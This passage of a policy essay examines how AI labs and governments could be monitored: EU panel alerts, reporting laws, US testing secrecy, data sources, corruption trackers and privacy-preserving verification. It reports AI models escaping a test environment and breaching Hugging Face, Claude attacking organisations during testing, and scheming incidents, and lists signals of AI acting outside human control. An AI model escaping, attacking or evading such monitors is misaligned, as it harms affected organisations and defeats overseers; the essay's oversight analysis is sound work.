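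The rules do less to make the panel independent of the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and, on the panel's recommendation, the chair. The AI Office helps run the secretariat. Experts receive pay for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts the panel prepares on its own initiative. Panel members would therefore probably have to work unpaid on an alert that embarrassed the AI Office.

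#### Whether the panel has used its power

Nobody appears to have reported a qualified alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning one. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but that requirement doesn't expressly mention alerts. The panel might therefore have sent one without the public knowing.

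The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until its full investigative powers began. But the Commission didn't appoint the experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

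The first serious case then reached the AI Office by another route. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The panel discussed such incidents at a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January.

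An alert would have added little here, because the companies had already made the incidents public. An alert would matter much more if the AI Office had overlooked a danger or preferred not to act. The panel has not yet publicly faced such a case, and it may struggle to detect a hidden danger without data that the AI Office controls.

Experts can work quickly on public evidence. A separate panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published an assessment of the Hugging Face breach on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions behind the breach: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, is also a member of the EU's panel. Because there are so few leading experts, the same people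 may define the danger for several bodies, and an error they share could affect each body's definition.

### Guided discretion

Bank regulators can use an indicator to inform a decision while still making the decision themselves. In good times, they can require banks to hold extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, to absorb losses in bad times. The BIS's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) combines a common formula with the authorities' own judgement to set the buffer.

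The formula starts with the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far a country's credit, as a share of its economy, has risen above its long-term trend. The buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less. Above that, it rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25%.

The national authority may still set the buffer at 0.5% or zero. In 2014, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) advised that the formula should not set the buffer automatically or bind the authority, partly because the gap works better in some countries and periods than in others. But EU law requires the authority to publish both the formula's result and its own decision every quarter, according to a later ESRB review. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, calls this approach "guided discretion", in which policymakers start from the indicator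 and then consider other data and qualitative evidence. The formula also helps banks anticipate decisions, according to a summary from the Financial Stability Board (FSB 2010).

A monitor of AI labs could work the same way. If a site's score passed 10%, officials could decline to open an inquiry, but they would have to record why. For example, they might have already confirmed that a customer was training its own model. Publishing the reason at once might expose a trade secret or harm an innocent lab, so officials could send it to an oversight committee and publish it a year later. Auditors could then count how often officials had declined to open an inquiry, and for which labs. Mehta's public index of AI capability would play a similar role.

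In the EU's alert system, the AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the implementing regulation doesn't require reasons when it closes an alert. Adding that requirement would make it much harder to suppress a warning.

Experience in banking suggests that officials may still pay little attention to the indicator. Döme and Sigmund studied buffer decisions across Europe in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* and found that authorities followed neither the Basel formula nor the other variables that the ESRB recommends. Some of them may have had good reasons, since the indicator is imperfect. But if an authority can depart from it every quarter without consequence, the duty to explain becomes a formality, useful mainly because outsiders can show when a decision differs from the formula's result. A monitor could go further by requiring a second body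 to approve any decision not to investigate a lab after officials had ignored, say, three flags against it.

### Setting targets for a government

A government can change the laws it is supposed to obey, and often controls the legislature. If it chose its own targets, it would probably choose ones it could easily meet. Four kinds of institution could set the targets instead.

Court orders with deadlines already provide precise targets. But courts rule only on cases that people bring, so they would provide no target for surveillance that people don't know about.

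An auditor-general, the head of a country's public audit office, can look for problems without waiting for a lawsuit. In Britain, this official is an officer of the House of Commons and can choose which departments to examine, but the law bars them from questioning the merits of the government's policy objectives. Such an office would be well suited to targets like rigged procurement and to setting the alarm level for them, but less suited to judging whether a new surveillance law goes too far.

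A parliament has the authority to decide the target and the alarm level, but its majority usually supports the government. One solution is to give some power to a minority. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A similar rule could let a quarter of legislators add a target to the monitoring system or demand to know why a flag was dismissed. The opposition would sometimes use this to embarrass ministers, so an auditor or judge should still decide whether the evidence meets the alarm level.

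Treaty bodies are further from any one government's control. International oversight can work on a modest scale, as it does for buffer decisions, which EU law makes national authorities publish next to a common benchmark. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that 20 other countries have signed the initiative and the EU supports it, while the United States opposes international regulation. Governments would have to agree on the targets before joining, and those with the most to hide could refuse to join or insist on vague wording. A treaty would therefore work best for narrow duties that many governments already accept, such as declaring large training runs by their own agencies.

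## Who holds the data about AI labs and governments

A duty to declare large training runs achieves little unless someone can check the declarations. The third premise is that a monitor can get the data for these checks without creating a worse concentration of power. At present, the data are spread across several sources. In the invented case, a utility had the electricity readings, job adverts might have revealed the search for forty engineers, and only the lab knew for certain what its chips were doing.

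The value of a source depends on what it reveals, how soon its data arrives, and who can cut off or falsify that data. The table gives rough judgements for a typical frontier lab.

| Data holder | What the data reveal | Delay | Who can cut them off | Who could falsify them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Training runs, internal use of models, incidents | None for the lab, often months for others | The lab | The lab |
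| Cloud companies | How many chips a lab rents and how heavily it uses them | Hours to days | The cloud company, or the lab by moving to its own site | The cloud company |
| Chip makers | Who bought how many chips | Often known months before use | The chip maker | The chip maker or a reseller |
| Power utilities | When a site is working hard | Minutes to hours | The utility | The utility, though it has little reason to |
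| Regulators | Whatever the lab had to report | Days to months | A legislature or the agency's head | The lab, which writes the reports |
| Staff | Secret projects, ignored warnings, motives | Unpredictable | The lab, by telling fewer people | An employee with a grudge |
| Outsiders | Buildings, hiring, misbehaviour by released models | Days to years | Satellite firms, local authorities, the lab | Anyone who files a false report |

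An AI lab has by far the best data about itself and the most reason to hide them. Its suppliers have the next best data, but some depend on the lab for much of their income. People with no stake in the lab mostly see its buildings, its job adverts and the models it has already released.

### The lab's own records

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) described a "significant information gap" about how labs use their most advanced models in-house. They proposed that labs document a model's abilities and safeguards before their own staff start using it, and share the document with selected government agencies. They also examined more than 20 AI laws and bills in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. California's SB 53 later defined the term more narrowly, excluding internal use.

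Even a lab may not understand its own records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

Anthropic discovered its own models' attacks by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It found three incidents at first and later a fourth. If each incident took up one transcript, a monitor with a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Occasional samples are therefore a poor way to look for rare events in a lab's logs, and a full search needs access that only the lab can currently give.

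Some of that access may be coming. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. An evaluator with such access could ask about strange traffic in May instead of reading about it in July. But a lab can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, and it might be most tempted to do so just after an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

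### Suppliers

Utilities' power readings arrive quickly, and a lab can't alter a utility's records. However, the readings give only indirect evidence of what a site is computing, and a site that generates all its own power may have no outside meter. Chip makers know about purchases long before anyone switches the chips on, but they know little about how the chips are used later. Cloud companies usually know more than utilities or chip makers, because they bill a named customer for the computing it uses.

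*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines what such companies and outsiders can see. The researchers wrote it for Arcadia Impact, which runs an AI governance research programme, and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety. They concluded that cloud companies and the companies that run models for customers hold many of the most telling data but have no obligation to pass them on. They studied AI systems that escape human control, so their findings apply only partly to dishonest companies.

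One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to the companies that run frontier models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Such monitoring could reveal that an agent is relying on a frontier model, but it would reveal much less about a lab's internal models, whose traffic may never leave the lab's network. Some providers also let business customers turn off logging of their prompts and the model's answers, which leaves the provider with no record of them to hand over, even under a court order.

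Suppliers also have strong reasons to stay quiet. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A supplier that reported such a customer could lose a large part of its expected income. Google has a different conflict of interest because it builds frontier models itself, so the labs that buy its computing power are also its competitors.

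Bollinger and colleagues present two conflicting answers to this problem. One interviewee thought labs and providers were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic solution. But in their recommendations for policymakers, Bollinger and colleagues say that compulsory disclosure is unlikely to succeed in the current political climate. They suggest rewarding companies that share warning signs with each other, the way financial firms pool signs of fraud.

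Fraud reporting is a weak comparison because the incentives differ. A bank that reports a fraudster protects itself from losses and gives up a tiny share of its business, while a cloud company that reports a frontier lab may gain nothing and lose its largest customer. A legal duty to report would suit suppliers better in one respect, since they could tell the customer they had no choice.

### What labs must report

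California, New York and the EU have each passed a law that requires frontier labs to send reports to a public authority. The table shows how far each law applied in early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
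| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is creating an oversight office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's law gives officials much more information than it gives the public. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the public cannot use the state's Public Records Act to obtain the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that labs send to the Office of Emergency Services, or reports from protected employees. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first seriously consider trade secrets and security.

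The public will get a little more information from 2027. According to the National Law Review, the Office must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents by 1 January, and the attorney general will publish similar reports on what whistleblowers disclose. Because there are only a handful of labs, a detailed account of a model deceiving its developer might identify the company, so the Office may have to leave out the details outsiders would need to check it. The law's fines reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

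SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. According to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the breach fell outside the law, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. A monitor that targeted unreported incidents under SB 53 would have had nothing to flag in this case, one of the most serious of 2026.

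California is still adding to its AI rules. On 18 November, the Governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Labs don't yet have to comply with New York's RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that it would take effect on 1 January 2027 and that the Department of Financial Services would have an oversight office. The law's 72-hour deadline runs from when a lab determines that an incident has occurred. If it had applied to OpenAI in 2026, the company could have argued that the 72 hours started with the July audit, not with the odd traffic in May.

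The EU's law requires a report that could arrive before any harm. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will meet it. A lab knows before a planned training run starts whether the model will meet the threshold. If the lab waited until the run crossed the threshold, the 100,000 chips in the invented case could reach ten times that figure before the notice was due. The duty covers models intended for the EU market, but it is less clear how far it applies to a model that a lab keeps for itself.

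The EU's code of practice interprets the requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" as a deadline of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Providers must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The AI Act does not generally require the Commission to publish what it receives, so a researcher outside government may learn little more from the EU reports than from California's.

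### What the US government receives and withholds

The US government can see some models before the public does. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* explains that President Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, although a lab that refused might face closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

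Labs had already made testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST (2026) says developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure the models' dangerous abilities. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. These tests give officials far better evidence of what a model can do than a lab's written summary would.

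The evidence may still come too late to control internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, so a 30-day window before the announcement would have opened nearly two weeks after they started using it.

The White House finalised its framework for this testing in August but had not released the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit filed on 1 September to obtain the framework and find out which companies are participating and what legal authority the scheme has.

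The government replied on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director identified 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record was the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the Office withheld under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret and privileged government discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

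Officials have good reason to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help criminals. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the names of the companies or the legal basis of the scheme.

The testing centre's independence is also in doubt. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department.

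The third premise is meant to rule out this concentration of power. A White House office could learn which unreleased models are best at hacking, while voters can't read the testing rules. Protect Democracy accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Its account is partisan because it is a party to the lawsuit, but a government with privileged knowledge of every lab would be well placed to punish one.

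### Staff who report wrongdoing

An employee can disclose things that no meter records, such as whether managers knew that a training run was undeclared. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects as whistleblowers and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who discovers a secret run might therefore not be protected.

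Labs can also limit what staff can report by telling fewer people about a project. An employee may be mistaken or know only one part of a large project. A monitor should therefore use an employee's report to decide which records to request, then check the report against those records. For example, if an employee says that a run began on 3 March, the site's power readings from that week can support or weaken the claim.

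### What outsiders can see

Satellite images show data centres under construction. Building permits and requests for grid connections suggest how much power a site will need, and job adverts suggest what the lab plans to do there. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues recommended combining satellite images with announcements of chip purchases. Such evidence can appear a year or more before a site opens. But the site in the invented case would look much the same from above whether it served customers or trained a secret model.

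Bollinger and colleagues list 12 signs that an AI system may be operating outside human control. They rate each sign on how reliably an outside analyst could detect it (feasibility) and how much it would reveal.

| Signs | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report that an AI system manipulated or disobeyed them; output that goes far beyond the task | High | High |
| Traffic to companies that run frontier models; plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
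| Unexpected outside connections, or a system copying itself | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records; public code and leaked passwords; incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records; recurring habits in how agents set up their infrastructure; odd sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

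Only two of the 12 signs, those in the first row, rate high on both counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used the first of them on a large scale. It examined more than 183,000 transcripts that users shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. But users can only share transcripts of models they can use, so this source will contain nothing about labs' strongest models if labs keep them in-house.

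The third row suggests that legal access could make a large difference. Outsiders without it have little chance of spotting a system that copies itself to other computers, but Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance as high for a regulator with access to the right records.

These ratings are judgements based on interviews and earlier research. The paper, published in June 2026, identified no confirmed case on which to test them. The attack on Hugging Face came to light a month later. According to KQED, the attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and Hugging Face said on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had forecast. Hugging Face could see what was happening on its own systems, but OpenAI's records were needed to establish that the agents were using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

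Public incident databases are similarly limited. Anyone can search them, but they include only incidents that someone has noticed, understood and reported, and neither governments nor companies have committed to investigating these reports. Labs also publish accounts of their own incidents, which Bollinger and colleagues advise analysts to treat like any other statement by an interested party, since a dramatic story about a powerful model may impress investors as well as warn the public.

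One interview also casts doubt on anomaly detection. An AI security engineer who had spent years trying to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically said "we never really succeeded at that". The engineer said signatures of known threats, written by people, had worked better. Power use at a single site is probably more regular than internet traffic, so anomaly detection might work better there, but a monitor would have to show this in trials.

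Bollinger and colleagues want an international body to combine these sources, at a cost of about $50 million over its first two to three years. They would fund it mainly through philanthropy and limit how much any one donor could give. They also warn that a monitor which borrows computing power from labs is badly placed to judge them. Funding would not give the body a right to the closed data, and they accept that it would need help from government AI safety institutes to get access.

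### What governments record about themselves

Governments keep more public records than labs do, but they usually also control the law that requires those records.

| Record | What it reveals | Delay | Who can cut it off | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders and contracts | Who won, at what price and against whom | Days to months | The government, by classifying a contract | Bidders and officials |
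| Spending accounts | Where public money went | Months to years | The finance ministry | The body that spent it |
| Asset declarations | Wealth that an official's salary can't explain | Often about a year | The legislature | The official who files it |
| Court files | Sworn evidence and orders | Months to years | A court, by sealing them | Witnesses, at the risk of prosecution |
| Audit files | Irregular payments and missing documents | Often a year or more | A ministry that withholds papers | The audited body |
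| Financial intelligence | Movements of money between accounts | Days to months | The government, by changing the law | Customers who give banks false information |

An asset declaration is weak evidence by itself because the official writes it. It is much more useful when a monitor can compare it with bank, land and company records. An official who wanted to hide a flat, for instance, would have to leave it out of the declaration and also keep it out of the land registry or register it in someone else's name.

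Financial intelligence units routinely make this kind of comparison. Banks and certain other businesses must report suspicious transactions to the units, which combine the reports with other records and pass the results to investigators. Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined the units in 20 countries for Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation.

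In France, someone disguised bribes to a mayor as funding for local sports organisations. Each payment looked legitimate, and the scheme became visible only when the financial intelligence unit connected several bank accounts and beneficiaries. In Chile, a mismatch between a police officer's income and spending led to a much wider investigation and more than 100 convictions. These units get reports from banks, and a bank has millions of customers and a legal duty to report, so it can report a mayor without putting much of its business at risk. A monitor of AI labs would lack this advantage.

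The units still have incomplete access to data. Of the 20, 14 can directly look up who ultimately owns a company, 11 can search law enforcement databases and only eight can see tax records. In more than half of the countries, it is legally unclear which databases the unit may use. Access then depends on informal cooperation, which another agency can end at any time.

A government can also stop collecting data without a court ruling or budget cut forcing it to. In March 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit stopped requiring domestic companies to report who owns them, though foreign firms still had to, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025). Freigang and colleagues say this weakened an important tool for tracing corruption.

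Units that investigate powerful people can meet more direct resistance. In 2018 Brazil's unit identified suspicious transactions linked to Flávio Bolsonaro, whose father Jair became president the following January. A Supreme Court ruling then temporarily suspended many investigations that relied on the unit's information. Later rulings confirmed that the unit could share such information, and the authorities eventually shelved the investigations into Flávio Bolsonaro. Freigang and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 countries had gaps in their rules for appointing and dismissing the unit's head, which could weaken the unit's independence.

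Their most important finding for predictive monitoring is how much of the units' intelligence investigators use. In some countries, investigators used up to 97% of the intelligence they had requested, but in some they used as little as 3% of what units sent on their own initiative. These figures are extremes, not averages, and part of the gap may arise because investigators ask about people they already suspect. Even so, a predictive monitor mostly produces flags that nobody has requested, so its work is more like the intelligence that units send on their own initiative.

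Freigang and colleagues blame overloaded investigators, many weak reports and a lack of feedback. Units in at least 14 countries had problems with report quality, including reports that businesses filed mainly to protect themselves. A monitor of AI labs could avoid some of this by agreeing with inspectors beforehand on how many flags they can handle and what evidence each flag must contain. Inspectors would also need to tell the monitor what they found.

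### A tracker built on outside data

South Africa has a monitor that doesn't depend on access to the government's internal systems. The Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation in Pretoria, describes its Anti-Corruption Tracker information system (ACTis) in *Can South Africa Catch the Next State Capture Early?* (2026). The institute wants to find signs of state capture, in which private networks and their allies in office take control of public institutions for their own gain. South Africa's Zondo Commission investigated such networks for four years and reported in 2022. The networks cost the country an estimated 500 billion to 1.5 trillion rand.

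An AI tool searches court records, audit reports, parliamentary proceedings, journalism and other public sources for names, relationships and behaviour that recur. Human analysts then assess the evidence and decide whether to raise any of nine flags:

- improper appointments
- co-opted key functions
- a climate of fear or favour
- corrupt awards
- financial malpractice
- obstructed accountability
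- manipulated public perceptions
- private gain
- shadow networks

A flag in ACTis therefore already includes some human judgement, but it still only indicates a need for scrutiny.

In July 2026 the institute analysed ten organisations in the water sector. It found signs of financial malpractice in nine, irregular contract awards in seven and improper senior appointments in six. Even if these findings are right, a flag that applies to nine organisations out of ten gives an auditor little help in choosing where to start. Combinations of flags may help more, and the institute treats a larger number of flags as more urgent, but it reports no precision or recall for these combinations.

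Public sources also have delays and gaps. An audit report often describes the previous year's spending, and a newspaper investigation appears only after a journalist has found the story. The tracker will therefore tend to find more wrongdoing in organisations that auditors and reporters already watch, and it could miss wrongdoing in a small agency that nobody writes about.

The system does make good use of missing information. Obstructing accountability is one of its nine flags, so an institution that withholds documents can attract more attention. A tracker for AI labs could likewise record late filings, safety reports missing from model releases, and regulators' questions that a lab is known to have left unanswered. These records wouldn't prove that a lab was hiding a dangerous model, but they would prevent it from avoiding scrutiny simply by staying silent.

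The institute has published about 50 free reports. It plans to launch the full site by early December 2026 and aims to cover around 200 institutions by the end of 2027. It hopes that parliamentary committees, the auditor-general and the Special Investigating Unit will use the reports. The Unit can investigate systemic corruption at a public institution only after the president issues a proclamation, so even strong public evidence may not lead to an investigation if the corruption involves the president's allies.

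## Ways to analyse confidential data without handing them over

South Africa's tracker uses only public sources, so it does not include ministries' internal accounts. A similar tracker for AI labs would lack their job logs. An organisation that needs such records for monitoring has to settle who will keep them.

### Who keeps the data

| Who keeps the data | If data leak | If someone lies | If the government changes |
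|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored institution, which answers questions | One institution's secrets get out | The institution can alter or omit records before it answers | The new government inherits no archive, but can stop asking |
| The state | Every institution's secrets may get out at once | Officials can compare reports, but the institutions still write them | The new government inherits everything |
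| An independent trustee | Every institution's secrets may get out at once | The trustee can compare reports, but could also lie | The new government can replace the trustee or rewrite its mandate |
| Several holders, who combine only results | One holder's secrets get out | Each holder can lie about its own part | The new government inherits past results and can demand new ones |

Labs would probably accept the first arrangement most readily, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Facebook gave outside researchers data on how people shared links. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that the data left out about half of its US users. An addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* says the missing users were those with no detectable political leanings. Facebook called this an error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher,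 was the first to notice it, after other academics had worked with the data for about two years. The Independent quoted one researcher who thought the academics should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid. This large, accidental gap lasted for years, so a lab could probably hide one training run for longer.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing use twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. If the government kept these reports in an archive, officials could more easily notice when one lab's figures looked unusual compared with another's. But a later government could use the same archive to find out which lab was most vulnerable to pressure.

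A trustee, such as an audit institute with its own board, would keep the archive away from ministers. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the weakness of this solution as the "recursive oversight problem". The trustee could also misuse what it knows, so somebody has to oversee it.

Analysts can avoid building an archive by leaving the data where they are. Government Digital Service (2025) describes a British pilot for international research on childhood cancers, some of which affect fewer than two children per million each year. Researchers need cases from several countries, but the NHS keeps control of its own records. AI labs have a similar problem, since no single lab produces enough cases to learn from and none wants to share its logs with the others.

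### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for a system that enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. The paper explains the framework's five parts by comparison with a letter.

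| Part | In a letter | In monitoring a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the contents from the postal service | Whoever runs the calculation can't read the lab's logs |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | The regulator can't work backwards from the answer to the logs |
| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote it | A chip maker signs its sales records |
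| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | The lab and the regulator can check that the agreed program produced the answer |
| Flow governance | Only the recipient knows the combination of the safe that carries it | No single body can change the question |

The framework responds partly to what the paper calls the copy problem, which is that once someone has a copy of your data, you can no longer control what they do with it. It also addresses the bundling problem, in which sharing one fact reveals others. A driver's licence proves that you are old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the doorman your name and address. A lab's job log has the same problem, because the records of how much computing the lab used also show what it was working on.

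These methods do not ensure that the question being asked is a good one. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious organisation could protect data perfectly and still use the results to manipulate people. A government could use the same tools to find out which lab employees had criticised the president. Flow governance is therefore the most important of the five parts for a monitor.

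### A question with a yes-or-no answer

Suppose three labs have each declared that their staff will use no more than 10^26 operations of computing internally in a quarter. The regulator wants to know whether any of them has passed this limit, and it should learn only yes or no. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes a formula for the amount each lab used:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

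Lab B used 20,000 chips for internal work, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. They ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed:

2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 20,000 = about 1.24 × 10^26

In units of 10^24, the limit is 100. Lab A, with 10,000 chips, used 62, Lab B used 124, and Lab C, with 5,000 chips, used 31. The correct answer is yes, because Lab B exceeded the limit.

The labs and the regulator must fix the limit and the number of questions in advance. A regulator that could keep changing the limit could halve the range of possible values with each question, and after twenty questions it would know the highest lab's figure to within about a millionth of the starting range. The labs and the regulator must also agree on what happens if the answer is yes. A sensible rule would be to ask the same question about each lab separately, so that an inspector knows which of the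 three to visit.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see or change what happens inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how enclaves work. In this example, there would be five steps:

1. The labs and the regulator agree on a short program that takes one number from each lab, compares it with 100, outputs yes or no and deletes everything.
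2. Somebody rents a machine with a suitable chip and loads the program. The chip contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to make a signing key.
3. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software it is running, and signs it. Each lab checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.
4. Each lab sends its number in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts it, but keeps its own memory encrypted with a temporary key, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
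5. The program sends "yes" to the regulator and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The labs still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against them.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method to protect real secrets on both sides, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and the enclave was meant to stop Google from seeing the questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public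 dataset.

The 2026 pilot ran on a machine with a single H100, and its report puts the computing overhead below 5%. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Because some of Google's code was proprietary, AVERI accepted that not all of it could be inspected or checked automatically. Google also owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI's protection against Google therefore depended partly on trusting Google. A regulator investigating a lab would need a company other than that lab in at least some of these roles.

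Larger models need clusters of chips, which the pilot did not test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves still need research before regulators can rely on them to verify AI workloads. Comparing three numbers is far less demanding, and an ordinary processor with an enclave could do it today.

### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data, and it needs no special chip. In one common version, each lab splits its number into random pieces. A lab might split 124 into 512, 847 and 765. These add up to 2,124, and everyone has agreed to keep only the last three digits of any sum, which gives 124.

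Lab B sends one piece each to computers run by the regulator, the national audit office and a university. Anyone who holds only two pieces learns nothing, because the third could make the total any number from 0 to 999. The other labs do the same. The three computers then exchange scrambled messages to compare each hidden number with 100, and combine the comparisons into one answer that only the regulator receives.

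All three bodies would have to collude to expose Lab B's figure, but any one of them could stop the calculation by switching off its computer. The designers could let any two computers complete the calculation, but then any two bodies could collude to expose the figure.

Official statisticians have tested this approach. From April 2024 to March 2026, the Estonian company Cybernetica worked on JOCONDE, a system for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It combines multi-party computation with enclaves so that statistical offices can calculate joint results without exchanging their data. The project produced detailed specifications and a small prototype, but not a working service. *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) argues that a shared service would avoid the waste of starting each pilot from scratch. In the United States, *Secure Multiparty Computation* (America's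 DataHub) lists an award of $1,350,447 for a single case study from September 2025 to August 2026, including the agreements needed to obtain the data.

JOCONDE requires everyone involved to approve each calculation. This suits statistical offices that want to cooperate, but in a monitoring system it would let a lab veto any question it disliked. A law could instead set a short list of questions that labs must answer, and require both the regulator and the audit office to approve any addition. A new government would then need the audit office's consent, or a new law, to add a question.

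### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In a classic example, a lab claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, but wants to keep the colouring secret.

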